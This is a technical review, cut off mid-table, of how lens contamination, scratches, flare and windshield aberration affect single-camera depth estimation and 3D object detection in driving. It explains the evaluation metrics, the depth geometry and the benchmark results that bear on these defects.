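# How lens dirt, scratches, flare and windshield defects affect depth estimation and 3D detection from a single camera

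## How one camera measures distance, and what can spoil its optics

Monocular depth estimation predicts distances from a single camera image, nearly always with a neural network. Cars with driver assistance, self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots use it, alone or with other sensors, because cameras are cheap and capture a lot of detail. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, but a camera records only how much light arrives from each direction, and software infers distances from how the scene looks. Mud on the lens, a scratched cover, glare from a low sun or a badly curved windshield changes the image before any software runs, so each could in principle change the estimated distances.

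A single image cannot determine distance by itself because each pixel gives only a direction. An object anywhere along that direction appears at the same pixel, and a car twice as large and twice as far away produces the same image. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bare wall that fills the picture, which can look the same from 1 m as from 5 m. The lens adds another ambiguity, because a near object photographed with a short focal length can look just like a far one photographed with a long focal length.

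Networks estimate distance from one image using regularities learned from their training data: cars have typical sizes and stand on the road, lanes converge with distance, and near objects cover far ones. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers once programmed cues such as shading, perspective, occlusion and blur by hand, and how networks now learn them from large collections of images. Some networks are trained on distances measured by lidar or other means, while others train without measurements, by checking that their depth estimates agree across stereo pairs or successive video frames. The newest networks handle different cameras better than older ones, but *DfD-GS* (2026) still describes absolute distance from one image as inherently ambiguous and largely inferred from learned expectations.

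Depth estimates get worse when cues are missing. Chang and Wetzstein (2019), in *Deep Optics for Monocular Depth Estimation and 3D Object Detection*, trained a network on white rectangles of random size, placed at random depths against black, all in perfect focus. These images contained no depth cues, and the network predicted the average depth for every rectangle. The effect is milder in real photographs. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of recordings in which a robot arm moved a camera along the same path, once over a table with objects and once over the bare table. 10 of the 11 networks made smaller errors of scale when the objects were present.

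The same study tested the networks on clean images. It counted an image as failed when fewer than half of its pixels had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. Over seven sets of everyday scenes, the best network, MoGe-3, failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of the failures across all networks, the shape of the scene was right and only its overall size was wrong. On KITTI, a set of drives around Karlsruhe in clear conditions, MoGe-3 failed on just 0.3% of images, so the learned cues work very well on ordinary roads in good conditions.

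### Depth maps, boxes and views from above

Research on degraded cameras covers three kinds of system, and an error in one does not correspond directly to an error in another.

Dense depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. MoGe-3 is a current example. Some of these networks output metric depth, in metres. Others output relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale factor and sometimes an unknown offset, so it needs calibration before a vehicle can use it. A depth map also doesn't identify objects, so researchers get a car's distance by averaging the depth over the part of the image the car occupies.

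Monocular 3D detection uses one camera at a time and outputs a box for each object. *WildDet3D* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent detector of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI. Each box has a centre in metres, a width, height and length, an orientation and a confidence score. Internally, the network predicts twelve numbers per box, only one of which encodes the distance. That number seems to be the hard one to predict. When Huang and colleagues supplied the true depth along with the image, the detector's average precision with text prompts rose from 22.6 to 41.6 on their own test set.

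Bird's-eye-view detection combines several cameras. The network extracts features from each image, places them on a shared map of the ground seen from above, and finds objects there. *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* (2026), a current design, uses six surround cameras and reduces each image to 704 × 256 pixels. Its training and test data come from part of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, and the usual benchmark for this line of work.

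The camera layout of the nuScenes car suggests that having six cameras gives little protection against one dirty lens. Its front and side cameras each cover 70° and point 55° apart, so neighbouring views overlap by about 15° (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Over most of the circle around the car, a single camera supplies all the visual evidence, so depth estimation there is still monocular. Some networks also use earlier frames, and the movement between frames provides real geometric information, but a dirty lens spoils those frames too.

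A 2D detector, by contrast, draws a flat rectangle around an object in the image but does not estimate its distance. A good deal of the research on dirt and glare uses 2D detection, so its results apply to missed objects, not to misjudged distances.

### How researchers score the errors

The most direct measure is the relative depth error, the predicted distance minus the true one, divided by the true one:

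$$\mathrm{RE} = \frac{d_{\text{pred}} - d_{\text{true}}}{d_{\text{true}}}$$

If a car is 20 m away and the network places it at 26 m, the error is +30%. If the network places it at 14 m, the error is −30%. A positive error makes the car seem farther away than it is, so a vehicle that relies on the estimate may brake late. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, an experimental study of deliberately scratched camera covers, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use this measure and subtract the error that the same network makes on the clean image. The subtraction is necessary because networks are often several per cent off even with a clean lens.

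For whole depth maps, researchers drop the sign and average over pixels. The mean absolute relative error (written Abs Rel or Rel) is the average size of the relative error, so 0.10 means that pixels are off by 10% on average. Its usual companion is δ₁, the share of pixels for which

$$\max\left(\frac{d_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{true}}}, \frac{d_{\text{true}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}\right) < 1.25$$

For an object at 20 m, an estimate counts as correct under δ₁ if it falls between 16 m and 25 m. That is an error of −20% to +25%, so people are slightly imprecise when they describe δ₁ as "within 25% of the truth".

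Both averages can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose a streak of light makes one car's estimated distance 30% too large and affects nothing else. If the car fills 1% of the image, it adds 0.003 to the mean absolute relative error. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the lowest such error that any network reached on clean images was 0.126. A mistake that could cause a crash would therefore barely change the average, so an image-wide average that worsens only slightly is weak evidence that a defect is harmless.

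3D detectors need different scores because they can also miss an object or report one that does not exist. Average precision summarises how many real objects of one class a detector finds and how many of its reports are false, across different confidence settings. On nuScenes, a report counts as correct when its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. Caesar and colleagues use distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then average the results over all four distances and ten classes to get the mean average precision, or mAP. The validation split, which researchers commonly use for testing, holds 150 of the drives and, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), roughly 122,000 objects.

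Detections are matched to real objects by distance in metres, so the car at 20 m with the +30% error, which is placed 6 m too far away, falls outside even the loosest limit. It is scored as one missed car and one false detection. At 10 m, a detection with a 35% error is only 3.5 m off and still counts as correct at the 4 m limit. A fall in mAP on degraded images therefore does not show whether the detector missed objects or misplaced them.

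The nuScenes detection score (NDS) mixes mAP with five average errors $e_i$, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right]$$

MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge, had an mAP of 0.304. Its errors were 0.74 m in position, 0.26 in size, 0.55 radians in orientation, 1.55 m/s in speed and 0.13 in attributes. In the nuScenes detection score (NDS), each error contributes one minus its value to a sum, or nothing if it exceeds 1, so the speed error contributes nothing and the other four contribute 2.32. Adding five times the mAP and dividing by 10 gives an NDS of 0.384. Caesar and colleagues compute the position error only over detections that match an object within 2 m, so a 6 m error can lower NDS only by reducing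 mAP.

*CAM3DNet* (2026), another multi-camera detector, still reports mAP and NDS on nuScenes. On the Waymo Open Dataset, it follows standard practice in reporting "Longitudinal Error-Tolerant" scores, which make allowance for errors along the line of sight. These scores are reasonable for ranking camera systems against each other, but less helpful for learning how large those errors get.

The last measure is target loss, the share of objects that a detector finds in the clean image but misses in the degraded one. It should be reported with the relative depth error, because a missed object has no predicted distance to compare. For that reason, He and colleagues exclude lost targets from their average distance shift, so the shift can be small even when many targets are lost.

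### Dirt, damage, flare and aberration

Before reaching the sensor, light passes through any windshield or protective cover, then through several glass elements and the aperture between them. Something can go wrong at each stage.

| Kind of degradation | Place in the light path | When it shows | Look in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination (dirt, mud, water, ice, insects, film) | On the lens, its cover or the windshield | In every frame until it dries, runs off or somebody cleans it | Soft patches, smeared areas, a milky veil |
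| Surface damage (scratches, chips, worn coating) | Same surfaces | The damage is permanent; the effect appears mainly under a bright, compact light | Streaks from the light source, a wider glow |
| Flare | At any dirt, scratch or aperture edge, and between glass surfaces | Only with a source far brighter than the scene | Haze around the light, streaks, coloured discs or arcs |
| Aberration | In the shape and material of the lens or windshield | In every frame and any light, often worse in parts of the image | Blur, colour fringes, shifted or stretched shapes |

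Lens contamination is a familiar optical problem. *Descriptor* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a version of nuScenes with artificial dirt, lists mud splashes, dust and road debris among its sources. It also lists raindrops and condensation, which smear and blur the view, and mist or humidity, which can leave a thin translucent layer on the lens. A camera focused on the road cannot also focus on a speck a few millimetres in front of the camera, so the speck appears as a dim or pale area with no clear outline.

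Kumar and colleagues attribute scratches to flying debris and to long exposure to temperature swings, which damages the protective coating. A scratch scatters light mostly at right angles to its length, so a headlight appears as an elongated band. Under diffuse or weak light, He and colleagues expect only a faint, spread-out effect. A scratched lens may therefore pass inspection in a garage but produce streaks on a dark road. Simulated scratches do not always reproduce this dependence on lighting. Kumar and colleagues blend scratches into their images as thin lines that stay visible in any light, which is closer to how a scratch looks to a person holding the lens than to what the sensor records.

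Wu, He and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* that every photograph contains some flare, because real lenses always scatter and reflect a small fraction of the light. Flare becomes visible when one source is many orders of magnitude brighter than everything else. Part of it comes from light scattering at dust, scratches and other imperfections, which produces haze and streaks around the source. The rest comes from reflections inside the optics. A bare glass surface reflects about 4% of the light and a coated one under 1%, and light that reflects twice can reach the sensor in the wrong place. A lens with five elements has ten surfaces, so there are 45 pairs of surfaces between which light can reflect twice.

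Each pair typically contributes less than one ten-thousandth of the source's light, according to *ISETHDR* (2024), a study of simulated driving scenes with extreme contrasts. That may be negligible against a sunlit road but can be plainly visible against an unlit one. *Flare7K* (2022), a dataset of night-time flare, similarly reports that in low light even a weak lamp's light can scatter into a streak across the whole frame, and that abrasion or specks on the lens noticeably enlarge the glow.

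The reflections usually lie on the line through the light source and the image centre. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023), a survey, reports that they also tend to move in the opposite direction to the source. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) identifies two commonly overlooked contributors to flare, the protective glass in front of the camera and the infrared filter near the sensor. The protective glass seems more relevant here because vehicle cameras often sit behind an extra pane.

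The categories overlap because flare is an effect of stray light, and dirt or scratches on the glass can cause it, as when a scratch scatters light from a headlight. It makes sense to classify a case by the defect when there is one, and to keep "flare" for stray light in a sound lens or for images where the cause is unknown.

Aberration is a slight error in how the glass bends light, and it is present even without dirt or a bright light. It can improve depth estimates if the network is trained with it. When Chang and Wetzstein trained a network on driving images with simulated chromatic aberration (different colours focusing at different distances), its typical depth error was 2.26 m, compared with 2.91 m with perfectly sharp images, because the colour fringes varied with distance and the network learned to use them. An aberration introduced after training, for instance by a replacement windshield,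 offers no such benefit, and a network that relies on fine blur to estimate distance could plausibly lose more accuracy than one that ignores blur.

Fog, rain and airborne dust are a separate problem from dirt on the lens, although the images can look alike. Fog lies between the camera and the object, so it dims a distant truck far more than a near bumper, whereas a film on the lens reduces the contrast of both. Chang and Wetzstein list haze among the traditional depth cues. Fog also surrounds every camera on the vehicle, while mud may cover only one, and a wiper cannot remove fog. Rain can affect the image both in the air and on the glass.

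Benchmarks do not always separate optical faults from conditions outside the camera. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested 42 depth networks on 18 kinds of image corruption. It grouped fog, snow and frost under weather and lighting, and put blur from bad focus with motion blur under sensor failure and movement. The average over all 18 is little guide to the effect of a dirty lens, and the results for single corruptions are more useful. The distinction is clearer in *UniDA3D* (2026), which uses artificial night, haze and rain versions of nuScenes and so provides evidence about conditions outside the camera.

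### Benign defects and safety-relevant errors

Two questions settle how much any experiment in this field says about ordinary driving. Was the defect benign? And was the error safety-relevant?

A benign defect is an unintentional one caused by wear, weather, dirt or manufacture. In the laboratory somebody has to apply the mud or cut the scratch, so whether a defect represents a benign one depends on how its pattern was chosen. Mud thrown at a lens at random can stand in for a benign defect, but a scratch that a computer positioned to push distance estimates one way cannot, even if a mechanic would take it for normal wear. He and colleagues searched for their scratches in this way and tested randomly placed ones as a control, so only the control results apply to everyday damage. A worst-case search can show that an error of some size is possible, but not how often it would occur by chance.

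An error is safety-relevant when it is large enough, and lasts long enough, to change whether the vehicle brakes or steers in time. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 6 m of the earlier example in a little over 0.4 seconds. If the error lasts for a single frame, which is one twelfth of a second at the rate of the nuScenes cameras, software that tracks objects over time may well smooth it out. Caesar and colleagues added the longest gap in an object's track to their measures for a similar reason, arguing that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. By that reasoning, a dried splash of mud that hides a cyclist all the way through a junction is worse than a conspicuous ghost that appears only briefly, regardless of how much each lowers mAP.

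## What geometry and optics predict about the size of the errors

The earlier example assumed a 6 m error. Geometry shows how much an image has to change to produce an error that large, and optics shows how much dirt, glare or a scratch can change it.

### Distance from apparent height

For this purpose a camera behaves like a pinhole. Rays from the top and bottom of a car cross at the lens and land on the sensor behind it. They form two triangles of the same shape, a large one in front of the lens and a small one behind. The car's height divided by its distance therefore equals the height of its image divided by the focal length, which gives

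$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance and $H$ is the real height, both in metres, while $h$ is the height in the image and $f$ is the focal length, both in pixels.

For a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels and a car 1.5 m tall, $fH$ is 1,800. At 40 m the car is 45 pixels tall. If the software misses 2 of those pixels, it divides 1,800 by 43 and places the car at 41.9 m, which is 1.9 m too far. At 80 m the car is 22.5 pixels tall, and missing 2 pixels places it 7.8 m too far.

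In general, $\delta$ missing pixels cause an error of

$$\Delta Z = Z\,\frac{\delta}{h-\delta} \approx \frac{Z^2\,\delta}{fH}$$

so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error in metres.

| True distance | Height in image | Error with 2 pixels missing | Error with 2 pixels too many | Missing pixels that cause a +30% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 180 px | +0.1 m | −0.1 m | 42 |
| 20 m | 90 px | +0.5 m | −0.4 m | 21 |
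| 40 m | 45 px | +1.9 m | −1.7 m | 10 |
| 80 m | 22.5 px | +7.8 m | −6.5 m | 5 |

A defect would have to remove almost a quarter of a car's height in the image to change its estimated distance from 20 m to 26 m, which a faint smudge is unlikely to do. At 80 m, losing 5 pixels of height is enough to cause the same relative error. Missing pixels cause slightly larger errors than extra ones, and they are more dangerous because they make the car seem farther away than it is.

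The effect of a pixel error depends on the resolution of the image the network receives. If software halves the image's width and height before processing, the focal length in pixels also halves, so a one-pixel error has the same effect as a two-pixel error at the original size.

### Distance from the point where an object meets the road

A camera at a known height can also measure distance without knowing the size of the object. The ray to the point where a car's tyres touch the road drops by the camera height $Y$ over the distance $Z$. On a flat road, that point therefore appears $fY/Z$ pixels below the horizon, and

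$$Z = \frac{fY}{y-y_h}$$

where $y$ is the vertical position of the contact point and $y_h$ that of the horizon, both counted downwards in the image.

*MonoMIP* (Ulurak and Kıraç, 2026), a study of a new 3D detector, gives the camera height in KITTI as about 1.65 m. With the same 1,200-pixel focal length, a car at 40 m touches the road 49.5 pixels below the horizon. If the software places that point 2 pixels too high, the estimated distance increases by 1.7 m for a car at 40 m and by 7.0 m for one at 80 m. These errors are close to those from the height formula because the camera is about as high above the road as a car is tall.

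The second method, unlike the first, is sensitive to camera tilt. Tilting the camera by a tenth of a degree moves the whole image by about 2 pixels. If the software assumes a fixed horizon, this has the same effect as misplacing every contact point by that amount. Hard braking can tilt a car by more than a tenth of a degree, and a windshield that bends light slightly could similarly shift part of the image.

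Ulurak and Kıraç also work out what happens when software treats a raised point as if it lay on the road. For a point at height $e$ above the road, the error is

$$\Delta Z = Z\,\frac{e}{Y-e}$$

If dirt or glare hides the lowest half-metre of a car 30 m away, and the software takes the lowest visible part as the car's contact point with the road, it would place the car at about 43 m, which is 13 m too far. A system that relied only on this cue would make the full error. The detector in *MonoMIP* starts from the height formula plus a learned correction, then refines the distance using image features projected onto planes at four different heights, so it does not rely on this cue alone.

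### Which cues depth networks use

Both formulas describe cues that a network could learn. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of these cues four published depth networks had learned. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into other images at simulated distances of up to three times the original.

In the first set of images, a pasted car shrank and moved towards the horizon as its simulated distance grew, as a real car would. Three of the four networks estimated these distances well, and the fourth overestimated them. In the second set, the car moved towards the horizon but kept its size. The networks' estimates still roughly followed the simulated distance, with some bias, and those of MonoDepth, the network the study examined most closely, were more scattered. In the third set, the car shrank but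 the point where it touched the ground stayed fixed, and none of the four networks' distance estimates changed, even when the car was a third of its original size.

The formula $Z = fH/h$ therefore describes these networks poorly. They behaved much more like the contact-point formula, including its sensitivity to camera tilt. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images at different heights to imitate a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees either way, all four networks detected the shift but underestimated it, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed. On ordinary KITTI images, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps moved only about 60% as much as the real one.

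The study also examined which parts of a car MonoDepth needs to detect it. The network still detected the car when its interior was erased. Without the bottom edge, only the two sides remained in the depth map, as a pair of thin objects. The researchers then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 background images. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the average distance error below 10%, measured against the network's estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath it, and MonoDepth seems to have learned to use that shadow as a cue.

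Removing or changing colour affected MonoDepth much less than removing texture. Its mean absolute relative error was 0.124 on normal images, 0.130 in greyscale and 0.128 with false colours. Replacing every object with the average colour of its class, which removed all texture, raised the error to 0.244. This suggests that a film that only tints the image should be fairly harmless, while one that removes texture and dark edges should not, but this is an extrapolation because none of these images contained dirt.

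Newer networks seem to depend less on single cues. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) repeated the tests on DPT, a newer depth network that uses a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. DPT still used the contact point, but less heavily than MonoDepth, and size alone still had no effect. MonoDepth often overlooked unfamiliar objects, such as a refrigerator pasted into the image, unless the researchers added a shadow, while DPT found the refrigerator with or without one. Mortimer and Wünsche point out that DPT had also trained on a much larger mixture of datasets, so its architecture may not be the reason for these differences.

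*DepthCues* (2024) tested 20 large vision models on six depth cues that people use: elevation in the image, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. Models that did better on these tests were also better at depth estimation, but none was consistently good at all six. This is weaker evidence about dirty lenses than the pasted cars are, because a model may encode size without using it to estimate depth. The only way to find out is to change the cue and see whether the estimate changes.

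### Why an artifact at the lower edge could matter more

If an artifact hides a strip 2 pixels high along the bottom of the car at 40 m, the height formula gives 41.9 m and the contact-point formula gives 41.7 m. Both overestimate the distance by similar amounts, so comparing them would not reveal the error. If the strip lies along the roof instead, the height formula still gives 41.9 m, but the contact-point formula gives the correct 40 m. A strip across the doors changes neither estimate.

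The 2019 networks relied so little on size that a missing strip of roof should hardly affect their distance estimates. A missing strip at the bottom of the car removes the cue they used most. In MonoDepth it would also remove the shadow that helps the network detect the car, so the network could miss the car entirely instead of estimating the wrong distance.

There are two reasons for caution. First, an artifact on the body can create its own edge. Even after van Dijk and de Croon added a shadow to the refrigerator, MonoDepth detected the refrigerator only up to the horizontal gap between its two doors. A bright streak across the side of a van might cut the van off in the same way. Second, the shadow under a car is a daytime cue. At night the road beneath a car may be no darker than the road around it, so these tests provide little evidence about the headlight streaks that worry people most.

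### How 3D detectors amplify small errors

Monocular 3D detectors often use the height formula explicitly. They estimate the object's real height and the height of its 2D box, then calculate the distance from the two. A small error in either height becomes a large error in distance, which researchers call error amplification.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, measured how much distance errors matter compared with other errors. They took a detector with an average precision of 11.12 for cars on KITTI and replaced one predicted quantity at a time with its true value. The true size raised the score only to 11.96, and the true heading only to 11.88. The true distance raised it to 38.01, and the complete true position to 78.84. When they instead started from perfect boxes and replaced only the positions with predicted ones,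 average precision fell from 99.97 to 12.13.

KITTI's strict scoring rule is part of the reason. A predicted car counts as correct only if its box and the real car's box share at least 70% of the volume they cover together. Ma and colleagues calculate that the predicted box for a car of average length, 3.53 m, can be at most 0.62 m out of place, even if it is otherwise perfect. With the example camera, measuring a car's height 2 pixels too short causes a depth error that exceeds this limit once the car is about 23 m away.

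Errors across the line of sight grow much more slowly than errors along it. For the example camera, shifting a car at 60 m sideways by 2 pixels in the image moves its estimated position by 0.1 m, whereas reducing its height by 2 pixels moves it back by 4.3 m. Ma and colleagues still found that sideways errors can matter far away. On KITTI images, a shift of 6 pixels sideways and 4 vertically displaces a car at 60 m by 0.61 m, nearly the whole allowance. *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022) measured the two components separately and found that errors along the line of sight dominate. It also reports that detectors often give a clearly visible object a high confidence score even when their estimate of its distance is badly wrong.

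*Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the other height in the formula, the object's real height. A network has to estimate from appearance whether a car is 1.4 m or 1.5 m tall, and the paper shows that an error of 0.1 m can shift the estimated distance by as much as 4 m. The formula gives the same result for a 1.5 m car at a distance of 60 m, since 0.1 m is 6.7% of the car's height and 6.7% of 60 m is 4 m. The paper pays less attention to the height in pixels because 2D detection is relatively accurate. That assumption is reasonable for clean images, but dirt and glare could disturb the height in pixels directly.

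*GUPNet* predicts a range of plausible heights and converts it into a range of distances. If the uncertainty in real height is $\sigma_H$, the uncertainty in distance is $f\sigma_H/h$, to which the network adds a learned term. The detector then multiplies its confidence score by $e^{-\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the total uncertainty in distance. An uncertainty of 1 m cuts the score to 37% of its value, and 2 m cuts it to 14%. A later version, *GUPNet++* (2023), also passes the uncertainty in distance on to the detection score.

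When a degraded image increases the network's uncertainty about a distance, the detection score falls, and software that ignores low-scoring detections may drop the object. The same optical defect could therefore cause a distance error in one detector and a missed object in another. The calculated part of the uncertainty treats the height in pixels as exact. If dirt hides part of a car and the detector draws a box that is too short but has high confidence, only the learned term can reflect the problem, and it may not do so if the training images were all clean.

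### A correction to the height formula

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, found a separate flaw in the formula. The nearest part of a car looks biggest and so determines the height of the 2D box. The formula therefore gives the distance to the nearest corner, while 3D detectors are supposed to report the distance to the centre. Zhang and colleagues add half the object's extent along the line of sight:

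$$Z_{\text{centre}} = \frac{fH}{h} + \frac{L}{2}\,|\sin\gamma| + \frac{W}{2}\,|\cos\gamma|$$

where $L$ is the length, $W$ the width and $\gamma$ the heading. For KITTI's average car, the correction is about 1.8 m when the camera sees it from directly behind and about 0.8 m when it sees it from the side. (The paper's description of the two cases appears to swap them, but the formula is consistent with this reading.) A detector built on the correction gained 1.44 points of average precision on the KITTI leaderboard.

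The correction removes a bias that made objects seem too close. It doesn't reduce the error from missing pixels, because $h$ appears only in the first term, so 2 missing pixels at 40 m still add 1.9 m. It also makes the distance depend on the estimated heading, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in size and heading carry over into distance. Mistaking a side view for a rear view adds just under 1 m for the average car, but almost 5 m for a truck 12 m long and 2.5 m wide. An artifact that causes an error in a truck's heading could therefore matter more than one that hides the edge of its outline.

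### Glare lowers contrast without moving edges

The geometric calculation assumes that a few pixels are missing. Whether a defect can cause this depends on how it changes the light, and simple calculations give rough limits.

Veiling glare adds about the same amount of light to neighbouring parts of the image. Define the contrast between two patches of brightness $L_1$ and $L_2$ as their difference divided by their sum, and write $L$ for their mean. Adding a veil of strength $V$ to both leaves the difference unchanged and increases the sum by $2V$:

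$$C' = \frac{L_1-L_2}{L_1+L_2+2V} = \frac{C}{1+V/L}$$

Suppose a sunlit road has a brightness of 100 and the shadow under a car has a brightness of 10. Their mean is 55 and their contrast is 0.82. Adding a uniform veil of brightness 55 halves the contrast to 0.41, and the shadow is now 42% as bright as the road instead of 10%. A network that relies on a very dark edge might no longer recognise the shadow. At night the mean brightness is far lower, so the same veil reduces contrast much more. A veil ten times as bright as the scene's mean divides contrast by 11.

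However, an even veil doesn't move edges. The step between road and shadow is still 90 units high and at the same pixel. The veil adds random noise, because the noise in a light measurement grows with the square root of the total light. If the veil doubles the total light, contrast halves, but the step becomes only about 1.4 times harder to distinguish from noise. The loss is greater if the sensor saturates, or if the camera shortens its exposure to avoid saturation, which compresses the scene into fewer brightness levels.

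Based on geometry alone, an even veil of scattered light should cause missed objects and lost lower edges more often than a consistent shift in estimated distance. An uneven veil is worse because it can hide one edge of a car but not the other.

### Small specks remove little light, but scratches can add a lot

Each point of a distant scene sends light through the whole aperture of the lens, and all of that light ends up at one spot on the sensor. A speck near the lens blocks only the part of the beam that it covers. If the speck has diameter $s$ and the aperture a larger diameter $D$, the greatest possible loss is

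$$\left(\frac{s}{D}\right)^2$$

An opaque speck 0.5 mm wide in front of a 3 mm aperture therefore removes at most 1/36 of the light, or about 3%.

Blur also spreads this loss over a wide area. If the speck sits 10 mm in front of the aperture, it dims a patch about 420 pixels wide in the example camera. The 45-pixel-tall car at 40 m would fit well inside this patch. The car, shadow and road would all lose the same 3%, so the contrast between them would not change. On a windshield 50 mm away, the speck would dim a patch about 84 pixels wide, still by no more than 3%.

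This protection disappears when the dirt is as large as the aperture. A splash of mud 5 mm wide, 10 mm in front of the same aperture, blacks out a circle about 240 pixels across and darkens a wider ring around it. The mud would hide the whole car at 40 m, probably causing target loss. Small apertures also give less protection. With a 1 mm aperture, the 0.5 mm speck can remove 25% of the light. The light lost to many small specks adds up too, although an even layer that removes 20% of the light mostly makes the camera lengthen its exposure.

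The 3% limit covers only the light that an opaque speck blocks. Pale dust in sunlight also scatters light into the lens, adding a veil of stray light to the image, and a water drop bends light from one part of the scene onto the image of another.

A scratch lit by a headlight is the clearest case of added light. Suppose the headlight's image covers 10 pixels and is 100,000 times as bright as the road next to it. If the scratch diverts 0.1% of that light into a streak covering 500 pixels, each pixel in the streak gains twice the brightness of the road, which makes the streak three times as bright as its surroundings. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the size of a scratch doesn't limit its effect as the size of a speck does. The scratch spreads light from a source that may be far brighter than the scene, while a speck can remove only the light the scene provides.

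The streak also has edges, unlike the blurred shadow of a speck. He and colleagues point out that a depth network receives the streak as ordinary image content, with nothing marking it as a lens fault. If the streak crosses the bottom of a car, it could brighten a shadow, hide the contact point or create a false one.

### What theory cannot settle

None of these calculations predicts whether a network will place an object too near or too far. A veil could make a car seem farther away, because distant things look hazy, or the network might ignore haze. Van Dijk and de Croon doubted that haze was a useful cue on KITTI, where distances are too short for it to build up. A streak that hides the point where the tyres meet the road should make the car seem farther away, but one that extends below the tyres could look like a lower contact point and make it seem closer. He et al. could shift distance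 estimates in either direction by choosing where to place the scratch.

Training can turn a defect into an advantage, as it did with colour fringes in Chang and Wetzstein's simulations. Ordinary defocus also helped in those simulations, cutting the typical error on driving images by 13%, and a lens shape optimised for the task cut it by 34%. The formulas above don't account for the images a network was trained on, which determined whether blur helped or hurt its estimates.

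The formulas treat each car separately, but a depth network estimates the scale of the whole scene at once, so an artifact in one corner of the image could conceivably change the scale everywhere. Jiang and colleagues also ran their 11 networks on four recordings of flat surfaces with printed patterns. In 43 of the 44 combinations of network and recording, the network consistently underestimated the distance. Each recording was a separate take, so the patterns may not be the cause. Still, it would have been hard to predict from geometry that such different networks would nearly all err in the same direction.

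Inspecting a depth network does not yet show how it will respond to a streak or smear that was absent from its training images. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) describes the decision processes of depth networks as still largely opaque, because they produce a depth map without indicating which image features influenced it. The sign and size of the response therefore have to be measured in experiments.

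## Simulated dirt, blur and flare added to driving images

The simplest way to measure how a network responds to a dirty lens is to keep the lens clean and alter the picture. Researchers take driving images that come with true distances or labelled objects, add a degradation in software, run the same network on both versions and compare the errors. If $I$ is a clean image, $T_s$ a degradation of severity $s$, $f$ the network and $E$ the chosen measure of error, the effect is

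$$\Delta_s = E\bigl(f(T_s(I))\bigr) - E\bigl(f(I)\bigr)$$

Both terms use the same scene, lighting, traffic and network, so any difference comes from $T_s$. How well the result applies to real lenses depends on whether $T_s$ changes the image as dirt or glare would and whether $E$ measures the mistakes that matter.

### Depth networks on blurred images

Kong and colleagues describe their 2023 benchmark, RoboDepth, as the first systematic robustness test for depth networks. They applied 18 corruptions at five severities to 697 KITTI test images, producing 62,730 degraded images, and built a smaller indoor set with 15 corruptions at four severities. More than a hundred teams entered the competition they organised around the benchmark.

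Only a few of RoboDepth's 18 corruptions imitate optical faults. Defocus blur and glass blur (the view through frosted glass) do so directly. Elastic transformation warps the image slightly, as uneven glass might, and the contrast corruption resembles veiling glare. Frost can form on a lens or windshield. The rest include darkness, snow, fog, motion, sensor noise and compression. None of the 18 simulates mud splashes, water drops, scratches or flare, so RoboDepth provides some evidence about blur and haze but no direct evidence about these other faults.

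Kong and colleagues combine the two usual depth scores into one depth estimation error:

$$\mathrm{DEE} = \frac{\text{Abs Rel} + (1-\delta_1)}{2}$$

This score is the average of the mean relative error and the share of pixels whose predicted depth differs from the true depth by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, a network with a mean relative error of 12% and 12% of its pixels beyond that factor scores 0.12.

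The table below lists six of the 32 outdoor networks. The column for blur, warping and colour loss averages results for four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), elastic transformation and colour quantisation (a reduction in the number of colours), so it is only a rough guide to optical blur. The clean errors are calculated from the published resilience rates. A network's resilience rate is its average accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

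| Network | Clean images | Blur, warping and colour loss | Weather and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | 0.119 | 0.204 | 0.257 |
| MonoDepth2, larger images | 0.114 | 0.242 | 0.288 |
| DIFFNet | 0.102 | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| RA-Depth | 0.096 | 0.293 | 0.229 |
| MonoViT | 0.099 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| MonoViT, larger images | 0.094 | 0.150 | 0.177 |

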